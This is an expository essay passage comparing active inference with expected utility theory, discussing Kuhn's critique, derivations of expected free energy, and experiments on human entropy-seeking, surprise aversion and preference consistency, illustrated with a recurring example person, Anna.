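The claim that active inference contains expected utility theory has a weaker and a stronger form. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), removing the value of information from expected free energy leaves expected utility. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues write that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory. They add that one could in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns to maximise reward) as an active inference algorithm, provided it meets their assumptions.

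The weaker claim is correct about the formula, but an agent that ignores the information term no longer minimises expected free energy. When the term stays in, Anna draws a card, which no expected utility maximiser with her preferences would do. The stronger claim relies on the freedom to choose whatever predictions and preferences reproduce an agent's behaviour. Utility theorists have a similar freedom when they redescribe outcomes. In both cases, we learn less from a theory's fit the more behaviour it can accommodate in this way.

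Kuhn calls the claim the *subsumption thesis* and disputes two comparisons that its supporters use. Both take place in a T-maze, a corridor that forks left and right. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1. The agent starts at the fork with two moves and doesn't know which arm contains the reward. It can use its first move to visit a cue that reveals this.

In the first comparison, which Sajid, Da Costa, Parr and Friston published in 2022, the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered it. The active inference agent visited the cue and did well, while the expected utility agent did badly. They argued that an expected utility agent places no value on information, so it is indifferent between visiting the cue and staying where it is. Kuhn replies that guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue before choosing an arm has an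 expected utility of 1, so the expected utility agent should visit the cue too. It would be indifferent only if it had to fix its second move before seeing the cue. This restriction also limits standard active inference, but expected utility theory doesn't require it.

The second comparison comes from *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, where the agent can leave a wrong arm and correct its mistake. If it guesses, its total reward is 2 or 0, and if it visits the cue first, its total reward is always 1. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between these options, while the active inference agent prefers the cue. The paper presents this preference as desirable caution and sensitivity to information. Kuhn points out that any concave utility function produces the same choice. For example, if utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and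 visiting the cue has a utility of 1.

Kuhn is right that neither maze separates the theories, although his agent and the active inference agent go to the cue for different reasons. His agent goes because the cue raises its average reward in the first maze and makes its reward less variable in the second. The active inference agent also values the information itself. If the cue revealed something irrelevant to the reward, only the active inference agent would have a reason to look.

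Kuhn's example is the paraglider choosing between a lower, safer mountain and a higher, riskier one, both of which give her an average height of 0.6 kilometres. He builds the active inference agent's preference distribution from the exponentials of the heights. Each climb has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so both climbs have an entropy of 0.67. They therefore have the same expected free energy, and the agent is indifferent between them. Utility theory can distinguish cautious paragliders from adventurous ones by the shape of their utility curves, but this agent has no such curve.

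The result depends on using the raw heights. If we use the exponentials of the square roots of the heights, the active inference agent chooses the lower mountain too, since the entropies cancel. Kuhn considers this reply, but thinks that giving each agent its own utility function fits badly with the philosophy behind active inference, which he describes as physicalist and non-subjectivist. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to derive preferences from physics, but it matters less to the many researchers who write down the preference distribution they want to study.

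### A bridge through limited deliberation

Kuhn also found a way to get from expected utility to something very close to active inference. His starting point is *information-theoretic bounded rationality*, a theory in which deliberation is costly. The agent begins with a default distribution P over outcomes, can move to another distribution Q, and pays more the further it moves. It maximises

(expected utility under Q) − (1/β) × KL[Q ‖ P],

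where a larger β makes deliberation cheaper. The best Q is proportional to P × exp(βu). Kuhn takes this solution as the agent's preference distribution, on the assumption that it doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. The agent then does best by choosing the action whose predicted results diverge least from it. If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, this is exactly the rule of minimising expected free energy.

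The bridge gives a possible reason for Anna to draw a card. Suppose her default is an even chance of running and television, and β is 1. Running for certain departs from this default by 0.69, and the card draw by only 0.19. After subtracting these departures, running is worth −0.92 and drawing a card −0.69. She draws a card because the extra departure outweighs what she would gain by running for certain. This explanation makes sense where control takes effort, as when someone tries to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees. It makes less sense for Anna, who could go for a run without drawing a card.

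When the agent can't observe the state directly, the two rules differ by exactly the ambiguity term, which active inference adds to the risk and bounded rationality leaves out. In the example of Anna's knee, running had a risk of 0.71 and an ambiguity of 0.33, so it scores 1.04 under active inference and 0.71 under bounded rationality. If Anna could also do something with a risk of 0.9 and no ambiguity, she would choose that under active inference and the run under bounded rationality.

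Kuhn concludes that active inference does not contain expected utility in general, but does in the simple case where utility equals reward and the agent either sees the state directly or infers it by exact Bayesian reasoning. Sweeney and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to active inference, reach a compatible conclusion. They find strong structural correspondences between active inference and theories such as Bayesian decision theory, but say that the frameworks are "not formally identical".

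### Where expected free energy comes from

Kuhn concedes that expected utility can't match active inference in one respect, its motivation from first principles. How much this advantage matters depends on whether expected free energy follows from those principles. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues looked for a single definition from which to derive all four formulas in common use, and found neither of the two obvious candidates satisfactory.

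The first candidate definition measures risk over hidden states. It can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but only two of the four formulas follow from this definition. The second measures risk over observations. All four formulas follow from it if the agent's preferences and predictions agree about how states produce observations, but nobody has justified it rigorously. The translation u = ln p\* relies on the formula that contains pragmatic value, which follows only from the second definition.

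Preferences over observations also can't always be converted into preferences over states. Suppose Anna's watch reports each day whether she is fit, but is right only 60 per cent of the time, and her preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.8 to the report "fit". Even if she were always fit, the watch would report it on only 60 per cent of days. When Champion and colleagues solve the equation for a case with these numbers, the preferred probabilities of the two states come out as 2 and −1, which is impossible. They stress that researchers can still build working agents with either kind of preference, even when they can't translate one kind into the other. Utility functions don't have this problem, because the utility of being fit can be the average utility of the reports that follow from it.

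Older papers sometimes treated the preference distribution as if it were one of the agent's ordinary predictions. Champion and colleagues prove that if preferences and predictions agree both about which observations each state produces and which states each observation indicates, they must also agree about how probable each state is. Anna could then want to be fit with a probability of 0.8 only if she already expected to be fit with that probability. More recent versions of the theory avoid this problem by keeping the two distributions separate.

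In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to bring perception and planning back under one principle by deriving planning from variational free energy, which an active inference agent already minimises in perception. To do this they add "epistemic priors", one of which makes a plan more probable the more varied the states it could lead to. In the card example, this prior favours drawing a card over running by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.6. One method of calculation can then cover both perception and planning, and it helped their agents plan in a maze where moves had random results. But the agent seeks varied outcomes because its designers chose a prior that favours them, so the derivation doesn't explain why a rational agent, or a person, should do so.

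Nuijten and colleagues also describe an easy mistake to make when treating a goal as evidence. Suppose we ask what Anna is probably doing, given that her evening goes well. Her utilities are 10 for a good run, 6 for television and 0 for a miserable run, and a run is equally likely to be good or miserable. This method gives running a score of ln(0.5 × e¹⁰ + 0.5 × e⁰) ≈ 9.3 and television a score of 6, even though the expected utility of running is only 5. Running scores too high because assuming that the evening goes well also means assuming that the run does. The fault is in the method, not her preferences, since she would stay in if she maximised expected utility with the same numbers.

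Other derivations start from physics. Champion and colleagues discuss one from 2023 by Friston and others, in which the different formulas do coincide if random fluctuations are negligible. Observations then reveal states almost perfectly, so the ambiguity term has almost no effect. Friston and his co-authors keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation therefore gives expected free energy the least support when an agent is unsure what state the world is in, which is also when expected free energy differs most from its rivals.

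### Trading belief against desire in decision theory

Prediction models express goals as probabilities, which can seem unusual, but standard decision theory doesn't fully separate probability from utility either. In Richard Jeffrey's version, a person ranks propositions, such as "I go for a run", by their *desirability*, which is the probability-weighted average utility of the ways the proposition could be true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, a person's preferences usually don't determine her probabilities, because we can change her probabilities and adjust her desirabilities so that her preferences stay the same.

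Suppose we set the zero point so that Anna's evening as a whole has a desirability of zero. If P is her probability function and V gives the desirability of each proposition, then the functions

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

represent the same preferences for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive. V′ rises whenever V does, so every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. Here are two descriptions of Anna, related by c = 0.25.

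| | Realistic Anna: probability | Realistic Anna: desirability | Optimistic Anna: probability | Optimistic Anna: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Television | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Miserable run | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

The realistic Anna thinks half her runs are good, and dislikes a miserable run as much as she likes a good one. The optimistic Anna thinks three quarters of her runs are good, but dislikes a miserable run three times as much as she likes a good one. Both are indifferent between running and television, and they rank every other pair of propositions the same way. As c approaches 0.5, Anna becomes almost certain that any run will be good, and dislikes a miserable one many times more than she likes a good one.

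Savage's theory rules out this trade because it assumes that Anna also has preferences about artificial bets, such as a good run if a coin lands heads and a miserable run if it lands tails. The trade is also impossible if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since then only c = 0 keeps every probability positive.

So both theories mix belief with desire, but in different ways. In Jeffrey's theory, a change in Anna's beliefs offsets a change in her desires, and her preferences stay the same. In active inference, turning her utilities into a distribution and scoring actions by their divergence from it can change which action she prefers. Current versions of active inference also keep p\* separate from what the agent expects to happen, which is a sharper division than Jeffrey's theory can draw from preferences alone. If Anna holds the kind of optimistic predictions that the earlier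 version of active inference used to explain action, her preferences might not show it, but we could find out by asking her how often her runs go well and checking her answer against her training log.

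## Experiments on whether people reduce surprise or maximise reward

Anna would draw a card to decide her evening if she minimised KL divergence, but would go running if she maximised expected utility. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) looked for the same difference in real people, using lotteries over snacks, in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*.

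Suppose Anna likes a cookie, a chocolate bar, a wafer and a packet of crisps equally, so her preference distribution p\* gives each a probability of 0.25. She can have the cookie for certain or a random draw from all four. Expected utility, the average of ln p\*, is −1.39 for both options, so an expected utility maximiser has no preference between them. The KL divergence from p\* is 1.39 for the cookie and 0 for the draw, so someone who minimises it takes the draw.

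"Minimising surprise" here means making the results as varied as one's preferences, which can require an unpredictable result. The draw is harder to predict than the cookie, but it has the lower KL divergence. All four snacks have the same surprisal under Anna's preferences, and the KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 for the cookie and 1.39 for the draw.

### The snack lotteries

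The researchers asked 20 students at the University of Salzburg not to eat for at least three and a half hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six from the middle of that student's ranking to avoid strong likes and dislikes. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different, equally likely snacks. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's choices at random and played out the chosen lottery. Half of the trials paired lotteries with similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

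Both expected utility and entropy helped to predict which lottery people chose, even after the researchers controlled for risk, which they defined as the variance of a lottery's utilities. They then compared statistical models with and without entropy by *exceedance probability*, the probability that a model describes more of the population than any other model does. The model with entropy had an exceedance probability of 0.99 over all trials, and 0.92 over the trials in which the lotteries had similar expected utilities.

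Fourteen people had a statistically significant tendency to choose the lottery with more snacks, three had a significant tendency to choose the one with fewer, and three had no clear tendency. Adding entropy also improves the fit for people who avoid it, so the figure of 0.99 doesn't by itself show that people seek entropy.

A second, more informative analysis compared the KL rule with the same rule minus its entropy term, so entropy could only count in a lottery's favour. The KL rule fitted better for 15 of the 20 students. One student accounted for about two thirds of its total advantage, although the method for comparing models across the group limits the influence of outliers. When the researchers assumed the same precision for everyone, the two rules' total scores were almost equal, and a different student, who avoided the longer lists, shifted the total strongly towards the rule without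 the entropy term.

The researchers also selected trials in which the KL rule gave one lottery a probability of at least 70 per cent and the utility rule gave it no more than 55 per cent. People chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had already fitted both rules to these same choices, so the result confirms that the KL rule describes those choices well. Testing whether it can predict behaviour would require new choices.

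### Entropy or a longer list

Because all the snacks in a lottery were equally likely, its entropy depended only on how many there were. Someone who felt that more was better would have made the same choices as someone who minimised KL divergence. Lotteries with unequal odds would distinguish the two. A lottery that gives one snack with a probability of 97 per cent and three others with 1 per cent each has an entropy of 0.17, whereas an even chance of two snacks has an entropy of 0.69. If Anna likes all the snacks equally, the KL rule favours the two-snack lottery.

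Some of the lotteries paired as having equal expected utility also probably didn't. The researchers paired them using ratings people gave before the experiment, which correlated only weakly with the ratings they gave afterwards, and the researchers considered the later ratings more accurate. This mismatch would add noise to the results, but it doesn't obviously explain why 14 of 20 people preferred longer lists.

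A utility theorist could say that people enjoy the suspense and count "a cookie from a draw of four" as a better outcome than "the cookie I knew I would get". Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model can include a bonus for entropy. They reply that minimising surprise requires the bonus, whereas a utility theorist adds it only after seeing what people do.

This would be a strong reply if active inference always required the bonus, but whether it does depends on how we describe the task. Suppose we treat "holding the four-snack lottery" as the hidden state and the snack as a noisy observation of it. The draw then has a risk of 0 and an ambiguity of 1.39, and the certain cookie has a risk of 1.39 and an ambiguity of 0, so both have an expected free energy of 1.39. The draw has a lower expected free energy than the cookie only if we treat the snack itself as the state.

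A later paper with the same first author, *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019), simulates an agent that is uncertain about the link between states and observations. The agent is drawn to an option with an unknown chance of reward because it can learn what that chance is. If it already knows the chance is 50 per cent, it has nothing to learn and may avoid the option, depending on its attitude to risk. The students knew the odds of every snack lottery, so on this version of the theory it is less clear why they would have wanted the longer lists.

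### Colours, images and doors

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours. After each choice, they saw a square in one of the chosen colours for four seconds and won nothing else. They again tended to choose the set with more colours, which is hard to explain in terms of food or money.

Boredom may help explain why people sometimes choose the less predictable option. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) had people choose repeatedly between two buttons. One always produced the same image, and the other produced images from a library of 449. Neither gave a reward. In three experiments with 49, 53 and 40 people, participants soon chose the varied button about 80 per cent of the time. Those who reported more boredom avoided the repeated image more strongly. Participants rated the task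 as unpleasant and dull, which was similar to how they rated boredom and very different from how they rated curiosity.

Another experiment with 148 people varied the size of both libraries. The difference in entropy between libraries of 1 and 8 images is the same as between libraries of 8 and 64, but people preferred the larger library much more strongly in the first case. Nobody sees enough images in 100 choices to experience the full variety of a library of 64. Seiler and colleagues found that the entropy of the images a person had actually seen predicted their next choice well.

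This evidence, from an independent group and with larger samples, supports the claim that entropy affects choices. But the reason could be that monotony is unpleasant, which a utility function can easily include. Boredom with repeated outcomes explains the snack results less well, because the students didn't find out what they had won until the end.

Nobody seems to have repeated the snack task. The closest follow-up is Rens, Lancia and colleagues (2023), *Evidence for entropy maximisation in human free choice behaviour*, which shares an author with the original. Participants walked through a virtual building and chose between a room with two available doors and a room with only one. A model that combined entropy with utility predicted their choices better than expected utility alone, and a second study found a similar preference for four doors over three. People also felt freer in the room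 with more doors.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues described the preference for longer lists as keeping one's options open, but in their task a random draw picked the snack. In the building, people did keep a choice for themselves. They may have valued that control, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that people like unpredictable outcomes.

### When surprise makes a reward worth less

Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They define surprise as the absolute difference between the reward someone receives, r, and the reward she expected, Q. In their model the reward is worth

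S = r − d × |r − Q|,

where d sets how much surprise lowers its value. The person then adjusts her expectation towards S.

Suppose Anna expects 20 cents from a slot machine that pays 0 or 40 cents with equal probability, and d is 0.5. Either outcome differs from her expectation by 20 cents, which reduces its value to her by 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents. A win is then worth 40 − 10 = 30 cents and a loss 0 − 10 = −10 cents, so her expectation falls towards their average of 10 cents. A machine that always pays 20 cents never surprises her and keeps its value of 20 cents. She comes to prefer this safe machine, although both pay the same on average.

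Sumiya and Katahira tested the model on two existing sets of data. In one, 16 people chose between machines like these. In the other, 163 people chose 200 times between four options that all paid €250 on average, with standard deviations from €0 to €70. The surprise model fitted both sets better than three other models: ordinary reward learning, learning with a curved utility function, and learning at different speeds from good and bad surprises. For the first set, Sumiya and Katahira allowed d to be negative, which would have meant that people enjoyed surprise, but the estimates were reliably positive.

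The last two rival models reproduced how often people chose the safe machine about as well as the surprise model did, so we can't distinguish the models by risk aversion alone. The surprise model's advantage probably comes from what people did immediately after each result. In simulations, its agents were slightly less likely than ordinary learners to repeat a choice after an unexpected win, which is a small difference on which to base a general claim about surprise.

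The two results don't directly conflict. If Anna likes four snacks equally, a random draw from them has high entropy, but the reward is never better or worse than she expected. With the slot machine, the amount she gets varies. She could enjoy not knowing which snack is coming and still dislike not knowing whether she will be paid.

The KL rule can also produce a preference for the safe machine. If p\* assigns a probability of 0.05 to winning nothing, 0.40 to winning 20 cents and 0.55 to winning 40 cents, the KL divergence is 0.92 for the safe machine and 1.10 for the risky one. So neither "people seek entropy" nor "people avoid surprise" holds for every kind of uncertainty, and the KL rule can fit either pattern if we choose p\* after seeing the choices.

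### Fitting both theories to the same choices

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted active inference and reinforcement learning models to the same choices. Their 25 participants looked for apples in an imaginary forest. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in one context and 2.4 in the other. The context changed at random over 120 trials, and on some trials participants could give a ranger one apple to find out which context they were in.

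The researchers compared one active inference model with two basic reinforcement learning models, only one of which learned the structure of the task. The active inference model had five adjustable parameters, and the others had two and three. Active inference scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The researchers plotted the scores but didn't state the margin.

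Participants nearly always asked the ranger when they could. Asking raises the average reward, so this doesn't by itself show that they valued information for its own sake. Someone who asks can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which yields 7.8 apples on average, or 6.8 after the ranger's fee. Without asking, either path averages 6. A reward maximiser who had learned the odds would also ask, just as Kuhn's expected utility agent visits the cue in the T-maze.

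When participants didn't know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. If each extra apple is worth the same to them, the KL rule predicts that they will prefer the risky path, because it has the same average reward as the safe path but more entropy. Sumiya and Katahira's model predicts that they will prefer the safe path. Participants showed neither preference, though an attraction to entropy could have been cancelled out if each extra apple was worth less to them than the last.

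A peer reviewer pressed Zhang and colleagues to compare the model directly with people's choices, and they added a comparison. The model matched the choices well overall, but it didn't account for people occasionally taking the risky path late in the experiment even when they knew they were in the bad context. The researchers suggest that people had forgotten what rewards the path gave and were checking.

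The preprint *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, of seven reinforcement learning models with eight active inference models. The 443 participants were 242 people with depression (many of whom also had anxiety), 147 with substance use disorders, and 54 healthy people. Each played 20 rounds of 16 choices between three options with unknown chances of reward.

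An active inference model won the comparison of fifteen models, with a protected exceedance probability of 1. The exceedance probability is the probability that a model is the most common of those compared, and the protected version is stricter because it allows for the possibility that the models are equally common. The winning model predicted 67 per cent of choices, where guessing would get 33 per cent. The exceedance probability doesn't measure how many more choices this model predicted than the best reinforcement learning model.

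### What a better fit shows about mechanism

Hakimi and colleagues' winning model included a forgetting rate, separate learning rates for wins and losses, changing amounts of randomness, and pessimism about options that the person hadn't tried. It might have won because it describes learning and forgetting well, even if people don't choose by minimising expected free energy. Researchers could test this by removing only the value of information from the model, much as Schwartenbeck and colleagues removed only entropy.

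Zhang and colleagues' model has a related problem, because it gives each person separate weights for reward, for learning the context and for learning what rewards the paths give, whereas the standard formula weights all three equally. The result is therefore evidence that information matters to people, but weaker evidence that they trade it off against reward at the rate the theory requires.

Outperforming basic reinforcement learning is only modest evidence for a theory, because several theories can do it. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024), reinforcement learning models with a hybrid exploration strategy fitted people's choices best. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) improved on traditional reinforcement learning by drawing on models of how animals search for food, scoring 14,116.5 against 14,746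 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better.

Zhang and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, which they say implies that for any behaviour and any reward function, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour ideal Bayesian decision-making. A good fit to the behaviour is therefore informative only if researchers limit which priors they may choose.

Recordings of brain activity are of limited help in deciding whether people reduce surprise or maximise reward. Zhang and colleagues measured electrical activity at the scalp and found that signals from frontal regions tracked expected free energy. But expected free energy includes expected reward, so a signal that tracks one will often track the other. Someone who maximised expected reward plus a bonus for exploring could produce similar recordings.

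The brain might also use surprise to work out which decision earned a reward, rather than to choose goals. In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser, 2024), 48 people made two decisions at a time and then saw two point scores, one blue and one yellow. Nobody told them which colour belonged to which decision. In the researchers' model, a person learns under both possible pairings at once and gradually relies more on whichever produces smaller prediction errors. In simulations, the model ended up favouring the correct pairing 999 times out of 1,000. The participants were trying to win points throughout, and the model used surprise only to match those points to decisions.

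### A choice that would separate the theories

Suppose Anna has one turn left on either of two slot machines. She knows the first pays out 70 per cent of the time. The second pays out either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and she thinks these equally likely, so her chance of winning on it is 50 per cent. With twenty turns left, it could make sense under both theories to try the second machine, because she could keep using it if it turned out to be the better one. On her last turn, what she learns can't earn her anything, so an expected utility maximiser who cares only about the prize chooses the first.

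In the version of active inference that values information about hidden states, a turn on the second machine has an information value of 0.37, the same as the run that tested her knee, and a turn on the first has none. If her preference distribution assigns 0.8 to winning and 0.2 to losing, she chooses the second machine because its expected free energy is lower (0.55, compared with 0.64 for the first). She would choose the first only if it paid out more than about 76 per cent of the time.

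A utility theorist could explain her choice by adding a taste for curiosity, so a single choice wouldn't distinguish the two theories. But active inference also predicts how much winning she will give up for a given amount of information, once we know how steep her preferences are. Experimenters could estimate that steepness from her choices between one pair of machines, then use it to predict her choices between the next pair without adjusting anything.

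## Experiments on whether people's choices are consistent

Whether we describe a person with a utility function or a preference distribution, we can predict their next choice from their earlier ones only if they rank the options the same way each time. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people rank options consistently since the 1950s, mostly with small gambles for money.

### The Allais choices

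Suppose Anna follows the common pattern in Allais's two choices. First, she takes a certain $2,400 rather than a random draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Then the 66 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, and she chooses a draw with 33 tickets that pay $2,500 rather than one with 34 that pay $2,400.

If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, her first choice implies that

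u(2400) > 0.33 × u(2500) + 0.66 × u(2400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u(2400) > 0.33 × u(2500). But her second choice implies that 0.33 × u(2500) > 0.34 × u(2400). These inequalities contradict each other, so no utility function for money fits both choices.

Minimising KL divergence from a preference distribution can't fit these choices either, even though it also violates independence. The rule scores each option by its average ln p\* plus the entropy of its results. In both choices, the average ln p\* of the $2,400 option exceeds that of the alternative by the same amount, D, which may be negative. The certain $2,400 has no entropy and its alternative has 0.686, so D must be more than 0.686 for Anna to take the certain money. In the second choice the entropies are 0.641 for the 34 tickets and 0.634 for the 33, so D must be less than −0.007 for her to take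 the 33. The rule allows only the opposite reversal, in which she gambles in the first choice and takes the 34 tickets in the second.

Sumiya and Katahira's model, in which surprise makes a reward worth less, fits the common pattern. If surprise lowers value at the rate d = 0.5, the value of the first draw settles at about $2,362, below the certain $2,400. The value of the 34 tickets settles at $351.70, below $352.60 for the 33. They built the model for people who learn from repeated results, so it doesn't explain why someone would make the Allais choices once, from a written description. But the fit suggests that people's dislike of uncertainty about money matters more here than any attraction to entropy.

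Violations of the independence axiom are easy to produce in a laboratory. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, choices that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Of those who had said they wanted their choices to satisfy the axiom, 75 per cent violated it. Because the researchers picked the questions to produce violations, this figure doesn't measure how often people violate the axiom in daily life.

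### Cycles or changes of mind

A true cycle in preferences would be evidence against both single-objective models, because a utility function and a fixed preference distribution each give every option one score.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that he could produce such cycles predictably. He used five gambles in which better odds came with a smaller prize. In 2007 dollars, the first gave a 7/24 chance of $28.00 and the fifth an 11/24 chance of $22.40, with equal steps between them. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that someone might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. She would then choose each gamble over the next. But the odds of the first and the fifth differ too much to ignore, so she might choose the fifth over the first and complete a cycle.

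Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their earlier answers. People often gave different answers to the same question, so Tversky counted the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred.

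Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explain in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this method can find cycles in the choices of someone whose preferences are never circular. Suppose Anna finishes work equally often beside the park, the pool and the cinema, and a one-way bus loop runs from the park to the pool to the cinema and back. Whenever a friend suggests two of these places, she picks the one the bus reaches first. Over many days, she picks the park over the pool, the pool over the cinema, and the cinema over the park, each two thirds of the time. Tversky's method would count this as a cycle, although her ranking of the three places on any given day contains none.

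Regenwetter and colleagues tested a different hypothesis, that a person always has some complete ranking without cycles or ties but that the ranking can change from one moment to the next. This limits how often she can make each choice. For any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Someone who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If she chooses A over C only 70 per cent of the time, she fails this test but passes Tversky's. Anna on her bus passes this test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

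When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, six of his eight participants exceeded the limits, but only one by a statistically significant amount. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that only one participant's violation was significant even by Tversky's own criterion. Even so, by 2011 at least 110 later studies had cited Tversky as showing that people violate transitivity or similar principles.

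Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 818 choices, which covered updated versions of Tversky's gambles, cash gambles with equal average payouts, gambles for gift certificates, and distractors. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the limits significantly, which is about what chance would produce, but both came from the same student, which is harder to explain by chance. This student may have been a real exception, though failing the test doesn't prove that someone has circular preferences, because the test also rules out ties in preference.

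The test would probably have detected large violations. In simulations, it rejected 76.6 per cent of randomly generated patterns that broke the limits. But Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model in which people sometimes have circular preferences might fit the same data.

In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and came to a less reassuring view. Their model assumes that people compare gambles feature by feature, which can produce either cycles or an ordinary ranking. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many of these people violated Tversky's criterion in the way it predicted. Anna on her bus violates that criterion too, so these results don't prove that anyone's preferences are circular, but violations that a model predicts are harder to dismiss.

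Overall, the evidence for true cycles is weak, which supports both single-objective models. But the evidence for a *fixed* ranking is not much stronger, because Regenwetter and colleagues fitted people's choices by letting the ranking change. A utility theorist can explain Anna's changes by including the bus journey in her outcomes. If someone's ranking changes when nothing in her situation has changed, the theorist has to call the changes noise. Under the several-parties model, the changes could instead come from different parts of her being in control at different times. However, if the parts voted by majority, like the three flatmates, we would expect true cycles in at least some people.

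Most of these experiments provide little evidence about completeness, because participants had to choose one gamble or the other. In another experiment, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober let people say that they were indifferent, and complete rankings with ties fitted their answers. But someone who can't compare two gambles might also report indifference. A better test would be to add a dollar to one prize and check whether she now prefers that gamble.

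### Choosing and pricing

People's preferences can also change with the way we ask about them. Suppose Anna can have either a 90 per cent chance of £10 or a 20 per cent chance of £50. She takes the first bet, but when we ask for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says £8 for the first and £12 for the second.

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that people in several experiments quite often chose the gamble they valued less. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the pattern in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flaws in the psychologists' methods had caused it, so they designed experiments to rule those flaws out. In 1979 they reported the same pattern.

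Braga interprets this reversal in two ways. Anna's preferences may be intransitive. If her prices are accurate, she prefers the second bet to £10 and £10 to the first bet, yet she chose the first bet over the second. Or her preferences may depend on the procedure, so that naming a price and making a choice produce different rankings. We can distinguish the two by offering her a choice between £10 and the second bet. If she takes the £10, there is no cycle, and her price of £12 was too high. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used this kind of test in 1990 and concluded that most reversals happen because people overprice the bet with the large prize.

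This supports the view that people construct many of their preferences when someone asks for them. Anna might set a price by starting from the £50 prize and adjusting too little for the poor odds, but choose between the bets by looking mainly at the odds. On this view, she isn't reporting a value she already had in either case, and it may be a mistake to ask which answer shows what she really wants.

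A fixed utility function ranks the two bets the same way in both tasks, and so does a fixed preference distribution. Reversals are therefore evidence against both as complete descriptions of how people choose, and a supporter of either model must also explain how the question affects the answer. A supporter of the several-parties model could propose that asking for a price gives more influence to a part of the person that cares about money, but to explain reversals, the model would also have to predict which bet that part will overprice.

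### How inconsistent people are with a budget

When someone buys several goods at changing prices, we can measure how far her choices depart from any utility function. In the earlier example of swims and films, Anna spent £50 each month when the other month's bundle would have cost £40. Whichever bundle she prefers, she could have had it for £10 less than she spent in the month she bought the other one.

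*Afriat's efficiency index* measures the size of such conflicts by how much every budget must shrink, in the same proportion, for the conflicts to disappear. If Anna's monthly budget is counted as £40 instead of £50, she could only just afford the other bundle, so her choices no longer conflict and her index is 40/50 = 0.8. If each bundle had cost £49 in the other month, her index would be 0.98. Someone with no conflicts scores 1. One serious conflict can lower the index more than many small ones.

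Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account at an exchange rate that varied by round. For example, she might choose 60 blue points, 90 red points, or a mixture on the line between them. Each account had an even chance of being the one that counted. At the end, the computer picked one round to pay out, at €0.25 a point.

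The average index was 0.881, and 22.8 per cent of participants had no conflicts. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and all had at least one conflict. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones. Most participants were therefore much closer to having a fixed ranking than to choosing at random, although more than three quarters of all participants had at least one conflict.

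Older participants were less consistent than younger ones, scoring about 5 percentage points lower on the index, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than those with high incomes. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, so results from universities may make people in general look more consistent than they are.

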